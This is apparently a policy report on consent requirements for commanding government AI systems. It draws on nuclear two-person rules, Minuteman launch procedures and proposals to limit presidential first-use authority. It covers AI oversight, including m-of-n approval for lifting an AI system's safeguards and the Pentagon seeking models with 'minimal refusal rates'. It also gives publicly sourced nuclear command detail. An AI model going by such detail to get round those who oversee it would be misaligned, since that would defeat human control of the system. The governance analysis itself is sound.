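# Requiring Several Officials' Consent to Command a Government AI System

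## What a consent requirement is and why it is proposed for government AI

A consent requirement is a rule under which an order takes effect only if someone other than the person giving it agrees. The US government already uses such rules in a few areas, including the handling of nuclear weapons and the rescue of failing banks. Some researchers want to apply them to government AI systems, meaning advanced AI models, or large groups of AI agents, that the federal government owns or directs. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a list of possible reforms from the research organisation Forethought, includes approval by several parties among the rules that would make it harder to turn autonomous weapons on domestic opponents.

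Suppose a federal agency uses an AI system to search intelligence data, and its engineers have set the system to refuse any search of Americans' messages that a court has not approved. The president orders the agency to remove that limit. A consent requirement would specify which other officials must agree before the engineers comply.

Statutes already forbid much surveillance of Americans without a court order, and the president's instruction would not change them. But such prohibitions are mostly enforced after a violation, through lawsuits or prosecutions, and a secret programme can run for years before a judge hears of it. A consent requirement is meant to stop such a programme before it starts, and how well it does so depends on what the second person has the power to do.

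### Consultation, concurrence, certification and the two-person rule

If the president has sole authority, the president's order is valid without anyone else's agreement, so the engineers check that it is genuine and lift the limit. Under all the alternatives, someone else has a say before the order takes effect.

A consultation rule requires the decision-maker to hear an official's advice but allows them to ignore it. If the rule names the attorney general, who heads the Justice Department, the attorney general can tell the president that the searches would be illegal, and the president can disagree and have the limit removed the same afternoon. Consultation then causes a short delay, may produce a written record, and gives the attorney general one chance to persuade the president.

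Concurrence is a named official's agreement, which an order needs to have legal effect. If an order to lift a limit on a government AI system requires the attorney general's concurrence and the attorney general refuses, the limit stays in place, and an engineer who lifted it anyway would be acting without authority. The attorney general can refuse for any reason, including thinking the order lawful but foolish.

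Certification is a formal statement by an official that an order meets a stated test, and its effect depends almost entirely on that test. If the attorney general need only certify that the order is authentic, certification lifts the limit even if the searches are plainly illegal, because the president did give the order. If the test is lawfulness, an honest attorney general who thinks the searches are illegal cannot sign, but one who thinks they are legal, though reckless, must sign.

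The two-person rule applies further down the chain of command, to the people who carry out an order. It requires a second qualified person to be present for a sensitive act or to act as well. For example, two engineers would have to enter a change to the AI system. This stops a single engineer who has been bribed or blackmailed, but it does little to stop the president, whose order reaches both engineers through their superiors, unless one of the engineers is willing to disobey.

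In this report, a concurring official is anyone whose concurrence or certification a rule requires. The engineers under a two-person rule are not concurring officials, because no one asks them to judge the order.

Federal law has long distinguished between consulting an official and needing that official's agreement, and Congress sometimes requires both in the same statute. Under the 2010 law on emergency guarantees of bank debt, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation writes its procedures "in consultation with" the Treasury secretary but sets the terms of the guarantees "with the concurrence of" the secretary. The secretary decides the ceiling for those guarantees but must consult the president.

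Federal rules on AI have so far relied on consultation, which is weaker than consent. Under the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), an agency's chief AI officer, "in consultation with" the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials, could waive safeguards for a risky AI application for up to a year and could renew the waiver. A privacy officer who objected could not block the waiver. The chief AI officer had to put the reasons in writing and, within three days, report the waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser.

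### A forged order, a mistaken order and an unlawful one

People who favour requiring a second official's consent often have different dangers in mind, and a rule that works well against one danger can be useless against another.

Someone may forge an order from the president by stealing credentials, imitating the president's voice, or slipping an instruction into the system from inside the agency. Certification of authenticity and the two-person rule are both well suited to this danger. An official does not need courage to expose the forgery, because the president also wants it caught.

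An order may be genuine but mistaken or impulsive. The president may have acted on a false report, misunderstood what lifting the limit would do, or be furious about a leak. Time and information matter most in these cases. Consultation can be enough, since a president who learns that the report was false will probably withdraw the order. Requiring an official's concurrence adds protection when the president will not listen. Refusing carries some risk for the official, though a president who has calmed down may be grateful.

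An unlawful order may also come from the president, who is the legitimate commander, understands what the order means and wants it carried out. Authenticity checks can't stop this order because it is genuine, and advice can't stop it because the president has already heard and rejected it. The remaining safeguard is to require another official to concur or to certify that the order is lawful, but the president then has a strong reason to remove any official who refuses. An official whom the president can dismiss may therefore be an excellent guard against forgery, a fair one against haste, and a poor one against deliberate abuse.

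A single order can have more than one problem. A president may be both angry and wrong about the law, and the official on the telephone may not know which problem is more serious.

Requiring a second signature also has disadvantages. The concurring official may be unreachable, mistaken, or pursuing a personal agenda, and may block a lawful and urgent order. Forethought concedes that some safeguards would slow the government's adoption of AI, considers this a serious drawback given foreign competition, and prefers rules that do not reduce capability much. Another objection is democratic, since voters elect the president but not the attorney general. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets current policy on AI for national security, President Trump traces public trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that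 starts with the democratic process. A subordinate's veto breaks that chain. The best reply is probably that a concurring official can stop an order but cannot issue one, and that elected legislators would have written the rule. That reply has less force if the veto covers orders that a commander must give in minutes.

### How officials get and lose their posts

Whether the attorney general's refusal holds depends on what the president can do next.

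The Constitution requires the president to nominate the most senior officials and the Senate to confirm them. The Senate confirms by majority vote, usually after a committee hearing. Cabinet secretaries, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and holders of more than a thousand other posts take office this way. Jay Clayton, for example, had a confirmation hearing before the Senate Intelligence Committee in July 2026 and was director of national intelligence by October (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Congress may let the president or a department head appoint lower-ranking officers without Senate confirmation. Close presidential aides, including the White House chief of staff and the national security adviser, need no confirmation.

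Dismissing an official is much simpler. Congress can remove an official by impeachment, but the Constitution gives the Senate no vote when a president fires one. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss an executive officer without the Senate's consent. A president can therefore fire a cabinet secretary at any time, without notice or a stated reason. A president can also relieve a general of command immediately, even where ending the general's military career would take longer.

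Congress has given some officials removal protection, which means the president may dismiss them only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. Most of these officials sit on multi-member commissions. In June 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about how much of this protection Congress may still require.

When an official is dismissed, an acting official can step in the same day to perform the duties of the office temporarily, without Senate confirmation to it. The main statute, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, gives this role by default to the departing official's first assistant, normally the deputy. The president may instead choose an official whom the Senate has confirmed to another post, or a senior employee who has worked at the agency for at least 90 days of the preceding year. An acting official can generally serve for 210 days, and longer while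 a nomination is before the Senate. Some offices have their own line of succession in law. At the Justice Department, for example, the deputy attorney general comes next.

The 1998 act applies when an officer "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, and lawyers disagree about whether it lets a president fire an official and then choose the acting replacement. Even if it doesn't, a deputy may take over under a separate statute. An acting official ordinarily has the powers of the office, so if the surveillance rule requires only the consent of "the attorney general", an acting attorney general can give it. The Senate's slow confirmation process therefore protects a consent requirement only if the rule requires a confirmed official.

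### What the federal government runs today

The surveillance order is hypothetical, but the federal government already uses frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) for sensitive work. Private companies build most of the models it uses.

The armed forces are the clearest case. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon runs commercial frontier models on classified systems and on unclassified tools. Its general portal, GenAI.mil, first offered Google's Gemini and added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT at the end of August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Forethought cites reports that Anthropic's Claude played a part in the raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and helped with targeting during fighting with Iran. But adoption is uneven.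 One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil could not access the official's inbox or build agents, and that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription. Yet in July the portal's task force had been training sailors in Hawaii to build agents.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic in effect sought a say over orders much like the one a consent requirement would give officials. It wanted contract terms that would keep its models out of certain uses tied to mass surveillance of US citizens and to fully autonomous lethal weapons. Defense officials answered that military software must be available for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by September 2026, while the two sides were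 still in court.

The June 2026 White House memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which military or intelligence missions depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This has a sound military purpose, since it prevents a supplier from switching off a system in wartime, but it also leaves a company that discovers abuse with little power to stop it. The model can't be relied on to refuse either. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported from records released through a lawsuit that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". That leaves officials to refuse, but Forethought warns that fewer people will be in a position to do so as AI takes over government work.

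The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the law, but those officials are all in the president's chain of command. The public text repeatedly tells officials to consult or coordinate with one another but never requires concurrence, though a classified annex may contain more. The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. The 2024 framework had prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, and from removing humans from steps critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Biden's successor cancelled those limits without a vote in Congress, just as they had been adopted. A later president could cancel a consent requirement in the same way if it rested on a presidential memorandum.

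Observers interpret the change of policy differently. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, accuses the administration of giving "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious and custodial approach in the memorandum and an executive order issued the same week. In that order, the president asked developers to voluntarily give the government certain new models up to 30 days before other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The two interpretations are compatible because the government has dropped specific limits on its own use of AI while taking a closer interest in what companies build.

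On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, using his administration's new name for AI. Clayton leads it with Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and personnel director Scott Kupor, and the four report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority and no budget. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers and the public, and nothing in the announcement puts it in command of an AI system.

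The Genesis Mission, through which the Energy Department applies AI to science, is the nearest thing to a federal AI programme. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the mission's first year. The mission's chief, Darío Gil, calls the goal an "Internet of Science", according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Private firms supply much of the technology. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. The June memorandum also gives Genesis a role in national security work and allows agencies to develop AI internally where commercial products are inadequate.

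A federally run developer of frontier models is still only a proposal. Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take direct equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026), but owning shares would not by itself let a president give orders to a model. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, was still arguing for public ownership at the end of October. Forethought also treats a government-controlled project as hypothetical, but wants its rules drafted now, including how power would be divided within it. It reasons that the government would probably set up such a project during a crisis, when officials use whatever plan already exists.

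## The two-person rule for nuclear weapon crews

The most familiar American rule against acting alone covers nuclear weapons. The US Air Force calls its version the Two-Person Concept. The rule applies to the mechanics who service a missile, the guards at an unlocked silo and the teams that handle launch codes, as well as to the two launch keys made famous by films.

### What the Air Force requires

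The rule is in Chapter 5 of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020). "Surety" is the military's word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. The Air Force issued this instruction in March 2020 and amended it in April 2022, and it is still in force. In January 2026 the secretary of the Air Force signed a new higher-level directive, the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), which restates general policy without changing the two-person requirements. The next month, in Spangdahlem Air Base's *Nuclear Surety Standards* (2026), the commander of that US base in Germany told safety staff to follow Chapter 5 of the instruction.

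The stated aim has become slightly more modest. An earlier instruction, the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), aimed to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform" an incorrect or unauthorised act on a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. The current aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The glossary still defines the concept as denying a lone individual access and letting no tampering go undetected, which in practice means that nobody should be able to get at a weapon without a competent witness.

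The rule applies inside a no-lone zone, any area that contains a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a critical component such as missile code equipment. The Air Force marks these zones at their internal entrances but forbids signs outside, where they would help an intruder.

A commander must authorise each member of a two-person team, and a supervisor must verify that each one has passed reliability screening, completed the training, knows the task's safety and security requirements and has orders to perform it. Each must also be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. The training includes a closed-book test of at least 20 questions with a pass mark of 80%, and staff repeat it every 15 months. Two people who hold only interim clearance cannot form a team, and a guard who controls entry to the zone cannot also serve as the partner of someone inside it.

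Staff must report a violation whenever a lone person in a no-lone zone has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if no harm resulted. The Air Force defines opportunity as having the time and physical proximity needed to tamper, so losing sight of a colleague for a moment is not always a violation. Where three or more people are working, one may go alone into a lavatory that gives no access to the weapon if the others know where that person is and why. Anyone who sees an unauthorised act must step in immediately to stop it.

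The U.S. Air Force permits departures from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the weapon's security. War exercises do not count as emergencies. Even in an emergency, its *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) prohibits firing a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

### Reliability screening and coded locks

Two unreliable people could defeat the rule together, so the military screens everyone who works with the weapons. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, describes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of the personnel file, proof of professional qualifications and an interview. An official then decides whether the person is reliable enough for the job. The military re-evaluates people periodically and removes anyone who no longer meets the standard from nuclear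 duties.

Wiese explained in *The myth of the big red button*, an article for an Air Force missile wing, that the screening programme weeds out both people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered. The Air Force wants crew members to catch a colleague's misconduct but not to second-guess the president.

A permissive action link is a coded lock, built into or attached to a weapon system, that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Minuteman crews likewise cannot launch without a code that reaches them from outside. The Air Force also divides up the codes and coding devices so that no individual, courier team or installation team ever holds everything needed to launch, even if two technicians collude.

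Blair (2015), a researcher and former missile launch officer, maintained that before 1977 crews had to set the Minuteman unlocking panel to eight zeroes, and that they all knew this code. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable or launch a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the lock gave no protection against the crews themselves, and only the other safeguards could stop them from launching without authorization.

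### How a Minuteman crew launches

Pairs of officers work 24-hour shifts in launch control centres, or capsules, about 60 feet underground. They oversee 400 Minuteman III missiles in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, according to a Stars and Stripes (2025) report on a launch demonstration.

1. A coded message carrying the president's order reaches the capsule through the military command system.

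2. Both officers authenticate the order, using material from a sealed container. Neither may proceed on the other's word.

3. The crew enables the missiles, which means unlocking them with a code. A code controller whom Wiese interviewed compared this to cocking a pistol.

4. The officers turn a key and three switches at the same moment. This takes both hands of both officers.

5. The key turn sends a "launch vote" to missiles in the crew's squadron. A launch normally requires another vote from a different crew.

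The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* puts the launch sequence for the older Minuteman II at less than five minutes. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* says the second vote on that system could come from another capsule or from an airborne command centre.

A rule that only required two officers in the capsule would fail if they conspired or if one held a gun on the other. The second vote guards against this because someone would also have to corrupt another crew in a different place.

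Other crews can also block a launch command. At least two capsules must normally be able to do this and to monitor each missile, and a crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command must start blocking it immediately. A single vote is subject to a timer of at least 30 minutes, which gives the other crews time to notice. The Air Force would have little need for that delay if one vote could never launch a missile, so one vote is probably enough when nobody blocks it, for example because an attack has destroyed the other capsules.

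When only one capsule can still monitor and block a missile, the Air Force normally removes that capsule's launch codes, so that its crew can stop a launch but not start one. At high states of alert, it can restore the capsule's ability to launch, but it must then add a second two-person crew, in effect to replace the missing capsule, and both crews must authenticate the order.

The two-person rule does not let a crew veto the president's order to launch. Wiese reported that crews in several capsules can together override a crew that tries to block an authorised launch, and an aircraft can launch the missiles if every crew on the ground has been compromised.

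### Keys too far apart for one person

The Titan II, a larger missile that the Air Force retired in the 1980s, is the clearest example of hardware enforcing the rule. Its crew had to turn two keys at the same time, and the switches were too far apart for one person to work both. Even an officer who ignored regulations or talked a partner into handing over a key could not turn both keys alone. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) cites the journalist Eric Schlosser's description of this design to show that the Air Force relied on physical infrastructure as well as regulations.

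Minuteman II also relied on distance, with switches 12 feet apart so that one person could not operate both at once. The present Minuteman III console is faster but still needs two people, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III*. It now prevents one person from operating it alone by having more controls than a person has hands.

### Documented violations

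Most of the publicly known lapses involve sleep. The U.S. Air Force lets one crew member at a time sleep during a shift, so only one officer watches the console for hours. Seals, locked containers and a heavy blast door compensate for the lack of a second observer. Both officers must be awake if the door is unsecured or almost any visitor is inside.

In April 2013, at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, an officer left the blast door open to get food from the cook while the other officer slept. Fox 13's *Missile doors left open while Air Force nuclear officer slept* (2013) reported that the officer lost $2,246 in pay for each of two months. The other officer admitted to similar misconduct "on a few occasions" and got a letter of admonishment. The next month, at Malmstrom in Montana, a crew let a maintenance team into the capsule while one officer slept. According to Time, the Air Force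 called the incidents "clear-cut violations" of its safety rules.

It is less clear how common these violations were. An Air Force spokesman said these were the only disciplinary cases over blast doors in at least two years, CBS News reported. But officials with direct knowledge of missile operations said many more violations had gone undetected, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Both statements could be true, because the spokesman counted only cases that led to punishment.

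In an earlier lapse, in July 2008, three crew members at Minot fell asleep in a rest area while they had classified launch code devices with them. The Air Force took them off missile duty, reprimanded them and docked their pay, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

These reports suggest that partners who share a bad habit may not report each other. The sleeping officer at Minot had broken the same rule before and was unlikely to report a colleague for it. The reports describe no tampering and no attempt to launch.

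### Forged, mistaken and unlawful launch orders

The two-person rule is very strong against a lone insider. One officer cannot work the controls alone, and even an officer who coerced a partner would normally need a second crew. The rule is almost as strong against a forged order, which would have to pass authentication by both officers in one capsule and normally by both officers in another. None of the four wants to start a nuclear war on a forged order, so each has a strong reason to expose one.

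Even if both officers are perfectly careful, they can carry out a genuine order that is based on a mistake. Authentication establishes where the order came from, but the crew has no way to find out whether the president has acted on a false warning. When the Air Force designs its equipment, it likewise treats targeting data from national command channels as valid on receipt for safety purposes.

The rule is no better at stopping an unlawful order from the president. Crew members must obey a valid order. Military law does not protect someone who carries out a plainly illegal one, but officers underground cannot tell the president's reasons from the codes they see. In the 1970s Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch was legal, considered and sane. The answers did not satisfy him, and when he kept asking, the Air Force forced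 him out. Wellerstein (2017), in *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, takes the case as evidence of what the Air Force means by "reliability".

Wellerstein expects that the military would somehow avoid carrying out an obviously deranged order, but doubts that it would stop a correctly authenticated order that was merely rash. Wellerstein thinks that counting on disobedience means hoping the system will break in a convenient way. That seems right, because although a crew might refuse, the Air Force has selected and trained its crews not to, and has built ways to bypass any that do.

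The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) explains this arrangement by describing a "usability paradox", in which an enemy must believe that the United States can use its weapons quickly, yet no individual or mechanical fault should be able to set one off. A second key turn adds almost no delay, but a debate among every crew about whether the war was wise would add a great deal, and an enemy might doubt that the missiles would be launched at all.

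### Why one crew member can stop the other

One officer's refusal is enough to stop the crew in a capsule from launching. The two officers must act at the same moment, so neither can act first and leave the other to go along, or rely on agreement given the week before. The hardware also makes refusal easy, since a reluctant officer only has to keep their hands off the switches and doesn't need to win an argument or file a complaint.

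Refusal is useful only if the person refusing understands the task. The University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016) describes two to three months of training in classrooms and launch simulators at Vandenberg in California, followed by another month or two at the officer's assigned base. The commander outranks the deputy, but still needs the deputy to turn the deputy's own switches. The deputy has learned the same procedures and can recognise a bad message or a wrong step.

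The crew commander also cannot replace the deputy, so if the deputy refuses, the commander cannot bring in someone more willing. Only officers above the crew can decide who serves in the capsule.

Superiors have used this power. In 2013 the Air Force stripped 17 officers at Minot of their authority to control missiles after a string of failings, including an inspection that gave their unit the equivalent of a "D" for its launch skills (Burns, 2013, *Citing 'rot' in ranks, Air Force sidelines 17 ICBM officers*). The Air Force had good grounds in that case, but superiors also removed Hering for asking a question about the president.

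Engineers could copy much of this design for a government AI system. Instead of widely spaced keys, software could use m-of-n approval, which releases an action only when enough designated people have approved it. The deputy's protection from the crew commander would be harder to copy. An attorney general whom the president can dismiss lacks that protection, and is in a position closer to Hering's than to the deputy's.

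## The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike, and proposals to add a second official

The two-person rule binds everyone who handles an American nuclear weapon, but not the president, who has sole authority to order its use. Senator Tom Udall raised this exception at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in November 2017 and asked whether at least one other person should have to sign off on a first strike. The chairman said that neither his committee nor its House counterpart had met on the subject since 1976. The hearing transcript, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), records how three former officials who knew the system expected it to function under a reckless president.

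The war with Iran revived the debate. In May 2026, three months after the United States began its strikes, Slovic and McDermott warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war had increased the nuclear risk from a president whose psychological traits they considered dangerous.

### From the briefing to the launch crews

Much of the process is secret. The most detailed public account is by Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*.

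A president considering first use, meaning the use of nuclear weapons before an enemy uses them, would normally consult advisers for days or weeks. But the president can also start the process without warning, at any hour, through the military aide who carries the "football". This satchel holds the nuclear war plans, including a one-page chart of the main options.

The aide arranges a secure conference with the president's senior advisers. They include the secretaries of defense and state, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options and their consequences. The president may then ask any of the others for advice but does not have to.

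Blair wrote that in exercises and real alerts over the previous decade, key advisers often were not notified in time to join the call. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

Staff in a Pentagon war room listen in and start drafting a launch order as the conversation develops. When the president picks an option, they ask for a code from a card known as the "biscuit" to verify that the speaker is the president, which takes a few seconds. They then send the order straight to the crews of the missiles, submarines and bombers. The message is shorter than a tweet and includes the name of the war plan, the starting time, and the unlocking and authentication codes that the crews need.

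Sending the order takes a couple of minutes, and the underground crews can finish their part in little more than a minute. As many as 400 missiles could therefore leave their silos within five minutes of the president's decision. Submarines need about 15 minutes to launch theirs, and nobody can recall a missile in flight. Bombers need about eight hours to get near their targets.

The president's own code cannot launch nuclear weapons. The war room and a few alternate command centres hold all the codes in the launch order, and their staff send the order after confirming that it came from the president. A consent requirement could probably work at this point, by forbidding the staff to send the order until another official agrees.

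### What the defense secretary does

Blair says the defense secretary's only part in a launch order is to give advice if the president asks for it, and that many people wrongly believe the secretary must confirm the order. Singh (2018), in *Unchecked and Unbalanced*, agrees that the secretary has no formal role in authorising a launch and that the president can bypass the secretary altogether.

Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official under President Obama, seemed to give the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a different account. He said the chain of command runs from the president to the defense secretary and then to the head of Strategic Command. If the order had to travel down that chain, the secretary could stop it by not passing it on.

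The two accounts probably describe different things. McKeon was explaining who answers to whom, while Blair was tracing the path of the message. It goes from the war room to the crews and reaches Strategic Command at the same time. McKeon also called the president the "sole authority" within the executive branch. So a secretary on the call can object and could try telling the war room to wait, but no known rule requires the secretary's agreement, and even consultation is only expected.

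### Why one person decides, and decides quickly

Sole authority began as a restraint on the military. President Truman wanted elected civilians, not generals, to control the atomic bomb. But presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also gave military commanders extensive advance authority to release nuclear weapons, and the government cut this back only at the end of the Cold War.

The process is fast because a president who waits may lose the missile silos and the communications needed to order a response. A missile can reach the United States from the other side of the world in 30 minutes, and one from a submarine closer to the coast can arrive in 15. In some scenarios, according to Blair, the president gets a 30-second briefing and has six minutes or less to decide.

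The "usability paradox" that the Air Force describes also applies to the choice of who may give the order. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, told the senators that giving more commanders the power to launch could frustrate an enemy's plans for a surprise attack, but would make an unauthorised launch more likely.

Feaver also distinguished cases in which "the military wakes up the president" from those in which the president wakes up the military. The need for speed comes almost entirely from the first kind, when warning of an attack has arrived and the president has little time to decide. A president who wants to launch a strike out of anger has no such deadline, but the same system would carry out the order just as fast. Most proposals for a second official therefore cover only first use and leave retaliation to the president alone.

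### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

On two occasions senior officials are said to have added a check of their own, without any law behind it.

In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger worried about the president's state of mind. Blair writes that Schlesinger and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger "reportedly" told the Pentagon to check with them before carrying out any strange orders from Nixon. The story rests on press reports and later recollections, not on a published order. Nixon resigned without testing the instruction, and it is uncertain how far down it went. It might not have stopped such an order unless it reached the officers on duty in the war room.

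The other episode is better documented, though its meaning is disputed. On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the Capitol, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met officers responsible for the war room. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* (2021) that Milley feared what President Trump might do. In their account, Milley told the officers that he was part of the launch procedure, whatever anyone else told them, and had each confirm that they understood.

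Milley gave the Senate a milder account that September. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, had called to ask about the president's control of nuclear weapons, and Milley had told her that only the president could order a launch, but that the president would not carry one out alone. He described the meeting as a refresher on existing procedure. He acknowledged that he was not in the chain of command but said he was in the chain of communication, as the president's chief military adviser.

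Both sides accept that the meeting took place and that Milley expected to be on the call, but they disagree about whether he was repeating a rule or inventing one. He was asking only to be consulted if the officers would just have made sure he was on the line. If they would have held back a valid order until he approved it, he had claimed a power of concurrence that no statute gave him.

Blair thinks Schlesinger's step may have been prudent but calls such arrangements unreliable and a bad precedent. An officer would have had to choose between obeying the president and obeying a superior who had no legal power to block the president's order. Each check also depended partly on the president not finding out, because he could have dismissed Schlesinger or Milley.

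### Whether a general could refuse

The official answer to worries about a reckless president is that the military must refuse an illegal order. General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, explained this duty to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2017. A nuclear strike, like any other, must be militarily necessary, must distinguish between military targets and civilians, and must not cause harm out of proportion to its military value. Senator Ben Cardin asked whether Kehler could have disobeyed the president if a first strike failed the proportionality test, and Kehler said yes.

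Senator Ron Johnson then asked about an order that had skipped the normal review. Kehler said he would have told the president, "I have a question about this," and that he was not ready to proceed. When Johnson asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know.

McKeon said the president would probably telephone the defense secretary and have the secretary order the general to act. If the general still refused, McKeon said, "you either get a new Secretary of Defense or get a new commander", and added that this would be a real constitutional crisis. The general's refusal would therefore block the order only until the president found a replacement.

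It is also unclear which orders a general would have to refuse. Senator Todd Young asked what legal standard applied, and neither Kehler nor McKeon could name one. Military lawyers have already reviewed the strike options in the war plans, so a president who chose one would be ordering a strike that lawyers had approved for at least some circumstances. Kehler, who had once served in a launch control centre, confirmed that the crews cannot settle the question either.

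Blair found these assurances unconvincing for a more practical reason. Because the war room sends the order directly to the crews, the head of Strategic Command would have to object during the conference. A cancellation sent after that would almost certainly arrive too late. In addition, a general could refuse an order only because it was illegal, not because it was a terrible idea.

Some senators feared that officers would disobey the president too readily. Marco Rubio warned against "bunker lawyers" up and down the chain of command who might disobey any order they disliked. This concern is serious because a military that chooses which presidential orders to follow is also dangerous. It is a reason to give a few named civilians the power to refuse, rather than leaving it to any officer who has doubts.

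### Who would have to agree

*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposes requiring two officials to certify any order to use nuclear weapons first. The defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could delegate this task. The requirement would not apply when the country was under attack.

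The two certificates are meant to prevent a president from launching without enough thought, and also to prevent officers from disobeying a president who has good reasons. The attorney general's certificate would reassure officers that an order was lawful, and without it they would have firm legal grounds to resist. The secretary's certificate would help guard against false orders inserted by hackers. Neither official would judge whether the strike was wise. Blair considers this one of the strongest proposals, but expects the legal certificate to be a rubber stamp unless lawyers write firm guidelines in advance.

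Jonas and McWhorter (2023), in *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, would require both the vice president and the defense secretary to agree to any first use of nuclear weapons. Once they had agreed, the president would still choose the size and type of strike. Jonas and McWhorter chose the vice president because that official is elected by the whole country and would take over the launch codes if the president died. They left out the attorney general, whom they consider too far removed from daily military matters, and noted that the defense secretary has lawyers who specialise in the use of force.

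Their plan deals with replacement more directly than the others. Under the article's proposal, the president could not fire an official for refusing, and acting officials could not consent. But their draft bill contains only the bar on acting officials. It also lets the deputy defense secretary step in when the secretary is not immediately available, and turns to the secretary of state if neither defense post has a Senate-confirmed holder. As written, a president could apparently fire the secretary, ask the confirmed deputy and, if the deputy also refused, fire the deputy and ask the secretary of state. The president would still need the agreement of the vice president, whom no president can fire.

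Other proposals avoid the president's appointees. In 2021, Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter suggested requiring the agreement of both the vice president and the speaker of the House, the next two people in the line of succession. According to Jonas and McWhorter, the two would check that the order was valid and decide whether the attack was legal, and their involvement would also guard against a president whose mental health had declined. In 2016, Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, proposed approval by a majority of six congressional leaders, so that the process could continue if one or two could not be reached. His alternative was approval by at least two Supreme Court justices.

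A bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would bar the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had passed a declaration of war that expressly authorised it.

| Proposal | Who must agree | What they agree to | Can the president dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | Defense secretary and attorney general, or people they designate | That the order is authentic (secretary) and legal (attorney general) | Yes |
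| Jonas and McWhorter | Vice president and defense secretary | First use itself | Vice president: no. Secretary: yes under current law |
| Gronlund, Wright and Fetter | Vice president and speaker of the House | The order, after checking that it is valid and legal | No |
| O'Hanlon | Most of six congressional leaders, or at least two justices | First use itself | No |
| Markey and Lieu | Congress | First use, as part of a declaration of war | No |

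The president can fire most of the officials who could reply fastest and who know most about military operations. Officials with the most secure positions are harder to gather and know less about the war plans. The main exception is the vice president, who is secure in office and close to the president's decisions. But vice presidents usually owe their place on the ticket to the president and may hope for the president's support in a later campaign, so being safe from dismissal does not make them independent.

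### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered limits on the first use of nuclear weapons for decades without adopting one. In 1972 the Senate voted 68 to 10 against an amendment by William Fulbright that would have required Congress to approve first use. The Markey–Lieu bill of 2017 attracted 81 cosponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate, but neither chamber voted on it.

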